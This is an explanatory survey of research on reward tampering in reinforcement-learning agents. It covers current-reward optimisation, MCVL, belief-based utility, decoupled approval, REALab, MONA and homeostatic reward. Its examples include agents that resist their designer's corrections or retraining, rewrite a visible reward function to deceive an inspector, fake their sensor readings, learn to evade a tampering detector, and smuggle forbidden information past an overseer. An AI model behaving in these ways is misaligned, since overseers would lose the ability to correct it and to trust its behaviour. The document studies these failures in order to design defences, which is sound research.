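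**The function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people or programs can read the function, because the agent may then rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Suppose our robot gets a reward for every room it cleans, and the building manager inspects reward functions and gives the master key only to robots rewarded for staying out of the offices. A TI-ignoring robot has a reason to install the approved function, because it expects to get the key and then clean the offices anyway. It assumes that its later actions will still follow its current function.

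**The function is state-based.** It scores an imagined moment by the state of the world, not by which reward function is in force at that moment. A function that scored each future moment as the function then in force would score it could bring back the original problem, because the agent would again be a standard learner. A function that subtracted points for every change to itself would give the agent a reason to keep the user away. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that such a penalty is unnecessary and might also prevent useful changes such as faster code.

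**The reward function is uninformative.** Knowing it doesn't help predict what will happen next. If it does help, a TI-considering agent may alter its reward function as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. For example, a robot could check whether anyone is in the building by corrupting its reward function and seeing whether somebody repairs it. TI-ignoring agents avoid this problem if they assume that their later selves won't be able to see their own reward functions.

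Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often not hold completely. Privacy looks especially hard to guarantee for a commercial system, because its developers will want to inspect its goals and may use what they find to decide whether to release it.

### The price of a stable goal

An agent that protects its reward function from careless edits also protects it from its designer's corrections. The robot that parks on the charging dock, for example, gets a return of 100. Its designer notices the dirty floors and comes to add a reward for cleaning. With the corrected function, the robot would clean, which yields a return of only 60 under the present function. A TI-considering robot therefore has a reason to avoid the correction, which would reduce its return by 40 by that measure.

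The problem is broader than a single mistake in the reward function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually, through changes to its utility function, will prefer to stop learning. A designer may also make an agent explore by taking occasional random actions, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. These actions usually lower the expected return, so the agent has a reason to remove them.

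The TI-ignoring robot accepts the new function because it doesn't consider how the change would affect its later behaviour. But the same indifference gives it no reason to avoid actions that would accidentally corrupt its own code, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues list such self-damage as the main risk for this kind of agent. In their 2016 analysis, only the agent that foresees changes to itself performs well, but in the rocks-and-diamonds grid that agent is the one that resists correction. The results differ because the 2016 paper assumes that the original utility function captures what the designer wants, while the grid starts with a function that doesn't.

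Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more. A designer who doesn't think about this may make the choice unknowingly by picking a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming that the best action will follow, tends to ignore later changes. Some variants of SARSA, a similar method that uses the action the agent actually takes next, tend to take them into account.

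### Learning the goal from the user

A TI-ignoring agent allows corrections but doesn't prepare for them. If it expects its instructions to change tomorrow, it will still use up resources today that the new instructions might require. Everitt and colleagues therefore examine agents that plan for updates without trying to steer them. They call this uninfluenceable learning, meaning that the agent's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

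In the direct version, the agent never treats its current function as the goal. The goal is the intended function θ*, which it can't observe, and everything the user says or does is evidence about θ*. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ* | data) ∝ P(θ*) × P(data | θ*)

The agent then values each state by the average reward over the candidates for θ*, weighted by their probability. Suppose the agent in the grid thinks it equally likely that the user wants the diamond or the rock. Delivering either one immediately has an expected reward of 0 per step, because −1 and +1 are equally likely. If the agent first spends two steps asking the user, it can then earn 1 per step for certain. With γ = 0.99 and a long future, asking first is worth about 98, so the agent asks.

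The agent gains nothing by forging the user's answer, since a forgery doesn't change θ* and leaves the agent less well informed. Under assumptions much like the three above, the agent's only motive for influencing the user's data is to make the data more informative. This is mostly welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also get information by forcefully interrogating the user.

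The design's greatest weakness is the term P(data | θ*), which describes how the user would behave for each possible goal. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes θ*, so the designer has to specify it. Designers commonly assume that the user pursues the goal more or less rationally. That assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, and it may describe real people badly too. If the formula implies that a correction carries no information, the agent will ignore it, even when the user is right.

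The program for such an agent must also include, in each simulated future, what the agent would learn along the way. A programmer could easily make the mistake of scoring every simulated future with the best guess of θ* from the data so far. This produces a TI-ignoring agent, which has no reason to seek out the user.

Another version requires a less precise model of the user's intentions. The designer picks a harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed that policy, then maximises that function without having to follow the policy itself. In the grid, it can work out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and so deliver the diamond. Walking around the user gains it nothing, because its actual route doesn't affect which reward function the user would have given it under the harmless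 policy.

This counterfactual reward depends on the agent having learned how the user updates the reward function, and on the user updating it the same way in the real and imagined cases. It can also fail when the user responds to something that happened only in reality. If a robot breaks a vase and its owner adds a penalty for breakages, the robot may disregard the penalty because it would never have received it had it stood still. Both versions can require a lot of computation.

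Everitt and colleagues suggest combining reward learning with the TI-ignoring design by making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the present reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### From principle to learning algorithm

These designs assume that the agent can consult its reward function, but most trained agents only receive a reward after each action. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapted the principle to such agents by applying it to what they learn from.

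Their method, MCVL for short, works with learners that store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Each item in the store is a transition, which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. From this experience the agent learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function, which predicts the return from any point onwards. Together they give an estimate of how good a policy is. MCVL treats each new transition as a proposal to change the agent, and uses the present estimate to decide whether to accept it:

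1. **Compare.** If the observed reward is close to what the reward model predicted, store the transition and carry on.
2. **Forecast.** Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the existing store and the other on the store plus the new transition, for the same number of updates (5,000 in a typical grid task).
3. **Score.** Simulate both resulting policies from the same starting states. Add up the rewards that the present reward model predicts, and use the present value function to estimate everything after the last simulated step.
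4. **Decide.** Store the transition if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

The agent itself then trains on the store as usual. It predicts what learning from an experience would make it do, so in the terms of the previous designs, it considers its own later changes.

One of the test tasks, Box Moving, illustrates the rule. The agent moves up and down a corridor and shifts a box by stepping on arrows. It earns 1 when the box moves up and loses 1 when the box moves down. A faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5, but to press it repeatedly the agent has to keep stepping on arrows that push the box down. The first time the agent gets the 5, its reward model has not predicted it, which triggers the check. The copy that trains on this transition learns to press the cell repeatedly. The present reward model assigns nothing for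 the 5 and still subtracts points when the box moves down, so this copy scores worse and the agent discards the transition. In a variant where the agent can collect the 5 without hindering the box, MCVL accepted the transitions and learned the best policy.

### A guarantee of 2ε

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the rule works if the estimate is accurate enough. Let J(π) be the true return of policy π under the intended reward, and Ĵ(π) the agent's estimate of it. Suppose that for both copies

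|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε

If each return estimate is off by at most ε, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. At worst, the estimate is ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other, so the errors cannot reverse a gap larger than 2ε.

The size of ε depends on the errors of the two learned parts. If the reward model is never wrong by more than ε_R, the value function is never wrong by more than ε_Q, and the simulation runs for n steps in an accurate model of the world, then

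ε ≤ ε_R × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × ε_Q

Most of the grid tasks used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. If the reward model is wrong by at most 0.05 and the value function by at most 1, an estimated return is wrong by at most 0.79 + 0.21 = 1, so MCVL is certain to reject anything that would lower the return by more than 2. Rewards in these tasks lay between −1 and 1, so returns could range from −20 to 20.

That is a useful margin, but ε_R is the largest error anywhere, including in the states where the agent can tamper. The reward model is most likely to be wrong in those states, because clean training data contain no examples of them. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. Each accepted transition could lose up to 2ε, and the theorem doesn't limit the total loss over thousands of them. However, the same estimator is applied to both copies, so many of its errors should cancel in the comparison.

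### Seven tasks

The team tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Two of the grid tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test environments that score the agent by a performance measure it can't see.

| Task | Goal | Unearned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | A cell at the bottom pays 5 |
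| Absent Supervisor | Reach the exit without crossing a forbidden cell | Crossing costs nothing when no supervisor is there, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Keep the tomatoes watered | Stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
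| Ant | Run forwards on four legs | Hard impacts at speed set off a faulty sensor, which adds a large bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards on two legs | Keeping the front end low at speed does the same |

The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final performance was close to that of an "oracle", the same learner trained on the true reward. In three of the four grids, MCVL reached a good score sooner than the oracle. Stopping all learning after the initial training would also have prevented the exploits, but in the robot tasks it left the agent with a much lower score.

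Opryshko and colleagues also tried simpler versions of the rule in Box Moving. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward kept the agent from learning what it needed to. Comparing the policy before and after a single update didn't reliably stop the exploit, because one update barely changes behaviour. By the time the behaviour changes, the value function already favours the exploit. Replacing a rejected transition's reward with a punishment also worked less well, because the punishments accumulate in the store and discourage the copies from trying the exploit. Later forecasts then no longer show where a bad transition would lead.

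Another comparison tested how much of the protection comes from forecasting. The reward model was frozen after the initial training, the agent learned from its predictions instead of the observed rewards, and the check was removed. This is the simplest form of current-reward optimisation, because the reward function never changes. The agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, but in Absent Supervisor nine of its ten runs scored below the oracle's worst. In one run of Ant, it found errors in the frozen model and drove its predicted return far above anything it could actually achieve. The check is therefore worthwhile mainly where the first reward model is poor, since it made training on the robot tasks take between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long.

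### Clean data and an undeceived model

MCVL can only protect what the agent has already learned to value, so the agent needs initial experience that contains no exploits. The grid experiments got this from safe versions with the flaw removed. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they almost never set off the faulty rewards. In Box Moving, 300 steps of safe training protected all ten runs, and without any, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. If the rewards in the initial data already favour the wrong behaviour, as in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle and collect boosts, the reward model will learn to score that behaviour highly and the check will allow it.

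The same dependence brings back the problem of correction. If the designer fixes a mistake in the reward after the initial training, the corrected rewards will disagree with the reward model, and learning from them will lead to behaviour that the model scores lower. The check therefore can't distinguish the correction from an exploit. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting estimate can entrench bad preferences, but they didn't test whether a designer could still change an agent's goal through its rewards.

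The check also became less reliable when the environment looked different from the safe data. Raising the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten in Absent Supervisor didn't change the rules, but the reward model's predictions became much worse and MCVL caught exploits less consistently.

In Tomato Watering, MCVL needed additional help because the bucket falsifies what the agent sees without changing the reward function. In a simulation that reproduces the agent's observations, standing on the bucket appears to lead to a garden full of watered tomatoes, so the present reward model gives that policy a high score. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. The researchers compare this to a person in a virtual-reality headset who still knows which room they are in.

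## Rewarding the believed state of the world instead of the sensor reading

The bucket in Tomato Watering increases the agent's reward because the reward depends on what the agent sees. Metoyer cites a similar result by Osei, in which a deep Q-network (a Q-learning agent built on a neural network) exploited a cheap sensor to get close to the maximum reward without ever achieving the true objective. One remedy is to base the reward on the state the agent believes the world is in, given everything it has seen and done. The agent then gets no reward from a reading it knows to be false.

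### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues adapt their grid of rocks and diamonds to show the problem. The agent now sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain floor tile, a fake diamond appears in one part of its view, and another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

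The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward function then counts several diamonds, although the grid contains only one. Current-reward optimisation doesn't help, because the present reward function already counts the fakes as real.

In the formal version, the observation at time t is

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the true state and Θₜ describes how the observation depends on the features that matter for the task. The agent can raise its reward in two ways:

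- action → state → observation → reward
- action → Θ → observation → reward

The second is reward-input tampering if it takes Θ outside the range the designer intended. Faking the view here also hinders the agent, which needs the same view to find its way. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can then fake that camera's input and still see clearly.

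### Utility computed on a model

Bill Hibbard's remedy, from *Model-based Utility Functions*, has two steps. The agent infers a model of the environment from its whole history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of the modelled world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of an action a for such an agent as

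V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to state s, u(s) is the utility of that state, and the sum is over all states. The formula contains no reward signal for the agent to falsify.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is the probability it assigns to its battery being charged, which is now 0.05. The meter shows "full" with probability 0.98 if the battery is charged and 0.02 if it is flat. If the meter suddenly shows "full", Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief to

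(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

Now suppose the robot has just clipped the meter to another, charged battery. The meter would show "full" whatever the state of the robot's own battery, so the reading is no evidence about that battery and the belief stays at 0.05. The robot gains no reward because it remembers moving the meter and knows that the meter measures whichever battery it is connected to.

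A robot whose model leaves out the wires would still do the first calculation and collect 0.72. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one causes much simpler failures, such as an agent shooting itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply is weaker for subtle errors, because a robot with a poor model of its meter may clean well for years, and the error may matter only once it touches the wires.

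Computing utility from states is also not enough by itself, because the state of the world includes the agent's sensors. Everitt and Hutter give the example

u(s) = dₛ(u′(s))

where u′ is some other utility function and dₛ is whatever distortion the sensor applies in state s. An agent with this utility function would rig its sensor just as a standard reward seeker would. To rule this out, utility must depend only on the rest of the world.

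They also consider functions that meet this condition approximately. If rigging the sensor can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it distorts the value of an action by at most ε. One way to keep ε small is to divide the description of the world into many small pieces and add up their utilities, so that the piece containing the sensor counts for little. This works only if the designer cares about all parts of the world roughly equally and the agent's internal description is structured somewhat like the world.

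### Rewarding histories and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues examine two kinds of reward function that use more than the latest observation. A history-based function takes everything the agent has seen and done:

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ)

The history records each visit to the tile that adds fake diamonds, so the function can withhold reward afterwards. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable history-based function always exists, since it can reward the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A function that rewarded the agent for finishing the task, however it did so, would be more useful but harder to write.

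An agent that plans with a predictive model usually keeps a belief state Bₜ, a summary of its history from which it predicts what it will see next. Bₜ may be a list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function computes the reward R(Bₜ) from this summary, so observations affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

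Changing the predictive model can change what this reward measures. Suppose the diamond is either in the goal area or outside it, and the reward is the first number in the belief state. A model that assigns a 90% probability to the diamond being in the goal area might represent this as (0.9, 0.1), which gives a reward of 0.9. After retraining, the model might list the states in the opposite order and represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward would then fall to 0.1 although the diamond hasn't moved, and the agent would get more reward by moving it out of the goal area.

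As with changes to the reward function, a TI-considering agent has a reason to prevent retraining, or to make sure someone updates the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to interfere as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private, but it will pursue the reversed goal once the model changes. The designer therefore has to check the reward function against the agent's beliefs after every round of training.

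To reward an agent for what it believes about the world, the designer has to know what its beliefs mean. If the reward function misreads some belief states, the agent has a reason to seek those states out. Everitt and colleagues argue that the beliefs can in principle be interpreted if the agent does not alter its model, because the relationship between states and beliefs then stays stable. With a neural network, someone still has to work out which of its internal numbers represent the thing being rewarded, such as a diamond.

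A belief state also can't contain more information than the history it summarises. If nothing the agent observes depends on whether the task is done, its beliefs can't show whether it is. For a model trained to predict observations, tracking the real diamond is useful only if the diamond might affect a later observation. In the grid it might, because the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the diamond's position wouldn't affect the predictions. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when the beliefs clearly show that the task is complete, so that the agent has a reason to look.

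Neither kind of function stops the agent from replacing it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an action that fixes all future rewards at a high constant. If the constant is high enough, agents that plan using beliefs or whole histories still prefer that action to any honest plan. A designer would therefore have to combine belief-based reward with a protection such as current-reward optimisation.

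### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's method requires the designer to write a utility function for the states of the agent's model, which may be unreadable. Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent learn the utility function from its rewards instead, a method they call value reinforcement learning. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, allowing for any rigged sensor.
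- C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) for all the functions that give state s a utility of r yields C(r | s), the probability that s is really worth r.

Treating reward as evidence about utility does not by itself make an agent behave differently from a standard reward seeker. After observing reward r in state s, the agent rules out every utility function that gives s a value other than r, so it values s at exactly r.

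In their chess example, the agent can steer the game into a neutral position or lose. It has two candidates for the true utility function:

| Candidate | Probability | Utility of neutral position | Utility of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also rig its sensor so that the reward is always 1. If it loses and rigs the sensor, only u₂ fits the evidence, so the agent predicts that it will conclude that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, and so it loses on purpose and falsifies the evidence that losing was wrong.

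Everitt and Hutter prevent this by allowing an action only if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The agent must assign the same probability to observing a reward as to that reward being correct. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 probability that losing is worth 1. Losing with an unrigged sensor passes, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

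The general proof uses the fact that, under this constraint, the agent's average belief after seeing the reward equals its belief beforehand:

Σ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The value of an allowed action then reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The agent's objective no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent can't gain by choosing an action for the evidence it will produce. It can still learn from the evidence that arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where you learn whether there is milk from what you see, not from deciding to look. The constraint rules out the equivalent of holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

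A test of the method used a toy world with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. A standard agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

The proof covers only one action and one reward. It also assumes that B and C already agree wherever the sensor is accurate. In the toy world, the agent worked out C from its reward predictions in two states where the sensor was known to be accurate, but a designer may not know of such states in a larger world. The constraint may also be too strict, because the agent might have no allowed actions if every action carried a tiny risk of a faulty sensor. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether a looser constraint would work.

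The method depends on the agent knowing when its actions would corrupt the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how badly an agent can do without that knowledge, even if it treats reward only as evidence. Suppose it explores ten states and settles on the one that seems best. The same observations could have come from a world in which that state has the lowest true reward, 0.1, and another has a true reward of 1. Corruption in just two states is enough to make this world look identical to one in which the agent chose correctly, and the agent then gets 0.9 less true reward per step than it could have, forever.

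A simpler version of reward as evidence is already in use for agents that operate computers. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) has a vision model judge whether a task is complete and treats the verdict as a noisy signal of success. The method builds on work by Wang and colleagues, who showed how to correct for known error rates. For example, if the judge passes 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, a learner can replace a verdict v of 0 or 1 with

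(v − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

After the correction, successes receive an average reward of 1 and failures 0. This works only while the error rates stay the same. An agent that learns to make unfinished work look finished will raise the rate at which failures are mistaken for successes, and the corrected reward will be too high.

### Learning about one state from another

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* traces the problem to an ordinary agent learning a state's reward only by being in that state. If a state inflates the reward the agent observes there, no other observation contradicts it. The paper proposes decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while in another, for example from a supervisor's comments.

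Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent's observations are corrupt in at most one of them. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, the agent observes both rewards in each state. If it observes (0, 1) both times, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise the observations in both states would be corrupt.

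More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true value of any reward that it can observe from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three of the five reports are correct and the agent can go with the majority. This assumes that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not the state it is asking about. If a supervisor gave the same wrong reward for a state wherever the agent asked from, the majority would be wrong.

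Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to actions in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor's approval accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent can ignore later rewards. The update changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

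Suppose the agent is equally likely to work or tamper. The supervisor scores working as 1 and tampering as 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever approval the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks the supervisor about the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. If it asks about an independently chosen action, tampering inflates half of the answers about each action, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5. Training therefore reinforces working more than tampering, even though the supervisor's answers are still corrupted.

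The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer, so it doesn't cover an action that raises only its own approval. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

### Reward stored in movable blocks

The same group at DeepMind tested the method in a 3D simulator described in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020). The simulator has no protected reward channel. It stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving a block falsifies either the next reading or all later ones, depending on which block the agent moves.

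In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored and observed values ever differed by more than 10. The table gives the results for the standard agents and for the approval agents trained by policy gradients.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
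| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward from the blocks, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The first agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental contact. Decoupled approval matched that rate. A Q-learning version did worse, at 12%, compared with 26% without decoupling.

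In tests on a standard agent that had not trained against it, the tampering detector caught every case. An agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The agent that requested approval for its own actions collected apples until it came near a block, then threw the block to raise its approval. Because it ignored later rewards, it had no incentive to search for blocks, but it still had an incentive to use one within reach. These experiments used approval from a network trained on the true reward, so they did not test how well decoupling works when a supervisor makes mistakes.

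### Approval without outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied tampering that takes several steps. Their agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and ignores all later rewards. In one test, an agent in a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box there. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so an ordinary learner blocks the camera.

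The MONA agent left the camera alone because blocking it brought neither immediate reward nor approval. When the researchers let the agent take more future rewards into account, it began to block the camera again. MONA doesn't prevent tampering that succeeds in a single step.

It also fails if approval depends on the results of an action. In another test, a language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and the loan was then accepted or rejected based on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. They calculated approval for each summary from the decision a frozen model made after reading it, an approach they relate to decoupled approval. The language model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Farquhar and colleagues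 conclude that the overseer should judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turns out.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the effect of an imperfect overseer. In the original team's data from neural-network agents, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes. With approval from a perfect overseer, the rate was zero and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers, one trained to recognise intended behaviour and the other hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, and Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run.

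## Rewarding the relief of bounded needs

The designs described so far try to stop an agent from earning reward by false means, but a designer can also limit the total reward available to it. Hunger sets a limit of this kind in animals. Food is very rewarding to a starving animal and less rewarding to one that is nearly full, and an overfed animal is better off not eating.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this idea into a mathematical theory of animal behaviour. It built on the work of the psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory that animals act to relieve their needs dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Keramati and Gutkin make the relief of a need the reward in reinforcement learning, so an animal can learn long chains of behaviour from it.

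### Setpoints, drive and reward

The agent has N internal variables h₁, …, h_N, such as energy, water and temperature. Each has a preferred value, its setpoint, written h₁*, …, h_N*. The drive is a single number for how far the variables lie from their setpoints:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for the whole list of variables, and the exponents n and m determine how steeply drive grows. With n = m = 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the setpoint. The homeostatic reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

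r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

A step that moves the agent away from its setpoints has a negative reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot has one need, a full battery, with a setpoint of 1. With n = 2 and m = 1, its drive is (1 − b)², where b is the stored battery level. At b = 0.6 the drive is 0.16. Charging to 0.9 lowers the drive to 0.01, so the robot earns a reward of 0.15. If it instead overwrites the stored level with 1.0, it earns 0.16 without gaining any charge. The formula therefore leaves the trivial maximum in place, but it changes how much the robot can gain over its lifetime.

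### Why the return has a cap

Write Dₜ for the drive at step t. The return over an episode of T steps is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(D_{T−1} − D_T)

D₁ appears twice, once as −D₁ and once as γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to every later drive except the last, which appears only once. So

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

The weights on the later drives add up to 1, so the return is the starting drive, D₀, minus a weighted average of the later drives. Because drive is never negative, the return can never exceed D₀.

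Keramati and Gutkin derive the identity for paths that end at the setpoint, where D_T is zero. Metoyer proves it for any finite episode and points out that it still holds if the agent can reset its needs directly. Overwriting a need only gives the variable another value, so the terms cancel as before.

A robot that starts at 0.6 can thus earn at most 0.16, however long it runs. When its reward was the gauge reading itself, tampering with the gauge raised its return from 60 to 100. With homeostatic reward, a robot that doesn't tamper and whose battery stays around 0.6 has a return of 0, while one that fixes its stored level at 1 has a return of 0.16. Tampering still earns more, but a modest task reward could outweigh the extra 0.16 if tampering interfered with the task. If it doesn't interfere, the robot can still tamper once and then clean, though it loses its warning of a flat battery.

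Farming is less effective under this formula, because a robot that rolls on and off its dock gains reward each time its charge rises and loses it again as the charge drains. The formula does not fix bad specification, since a robot can still get close to the cap without cheating by charging fully and never leaving the dock.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that homeostatic reward is related to reward shaping. Using −D as a potential would give a shaping reward of Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, which on its own gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another. The homeostatic reward is this quantity minus (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁, a small penalty at every step that is the agent's only reason to look after itself.

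### Staying near the setpoint

D₀ is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can raise its return only by lowering the weighted average of its later drives. Maximising homeostatic reward is therefore the same as staying as close to the setpoint as possible, with earlier deviations counting more than later ones.

An agent with homeostatic reward can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with homeostatic reward learned the same response, because a small deviation before the injection prevents a larger one after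 it. Hull's theory could not explain this behaviour, because the animal increases its drive when it lacks nothing.

The argument depends on discounting. At γ = 1 the middle term of the identity vanishes and the return is D₀ − D_T, which depends only on the first and last states. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk in the hills between a drop-off and a pick-up point, where descending brings reward and climbing the same height takes away the same amount. Without discounting, every route has the same total reward. With discounting, the best route goes straight down to the valley, stays there as long as possible and climbs back at the end.

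Suppose the robot's battery starts at 0.6. Under the first plan, the robot charges to 0.9 immediately and stays there for 100 steps. Under the second, it lets the battery fall to 0.1 at the first step and recharges to 0.9 at the last. Without discounting, both plans return 0.15. At γ = 0.99, the first still returns 0.15, but the second returns −0.65 + 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.80, or about −0.35.

The last term of the identity matters when training an agent in short episodes. In an episode of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, the final drive has a weight of 0.37, while the drive one step earlier has a weight of less than 0.004, so the agent has a much stronger reason to end the episode in good condition than to stay that way throughout.

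### Several needs and the case for moderation

Because the robot's drive is the sum of its squared shortfalls, the same amount of charge earns less as the battery fills. Charging from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.09, and charging from 0.9 to 1.0 earns 0.01. With several needs, this favours keeping them in balance. Suppose the robot's battery and water tank are both 0.4 short of full, and it has time to restore 0.4 in total. Putting everything into the battery lowers the drive from 0.32 to 0.16, while splitting the time equally lowers it to 0.08.

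The same curve discourages gambling. From a level of 0.6, a guaranteed gain of 0.2 earns a reward of 0.12, while an even chance of gaining 0.4 or nothing earns 0.08 on average. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent accordingly learned to prefer a place with a steady supply of food to one where the supply varied more but had the same average.

If n > m > 1, an urgent need also makes the relief of other needs less rewarding. With n = 4 and m = 2, a robot with one need has the same drive as before, and charging from 0.6 to 0.9 again earns 0.15. But if its tank is also 0.8 short, the same charge earns only about 0.02. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that calcium deficiency reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

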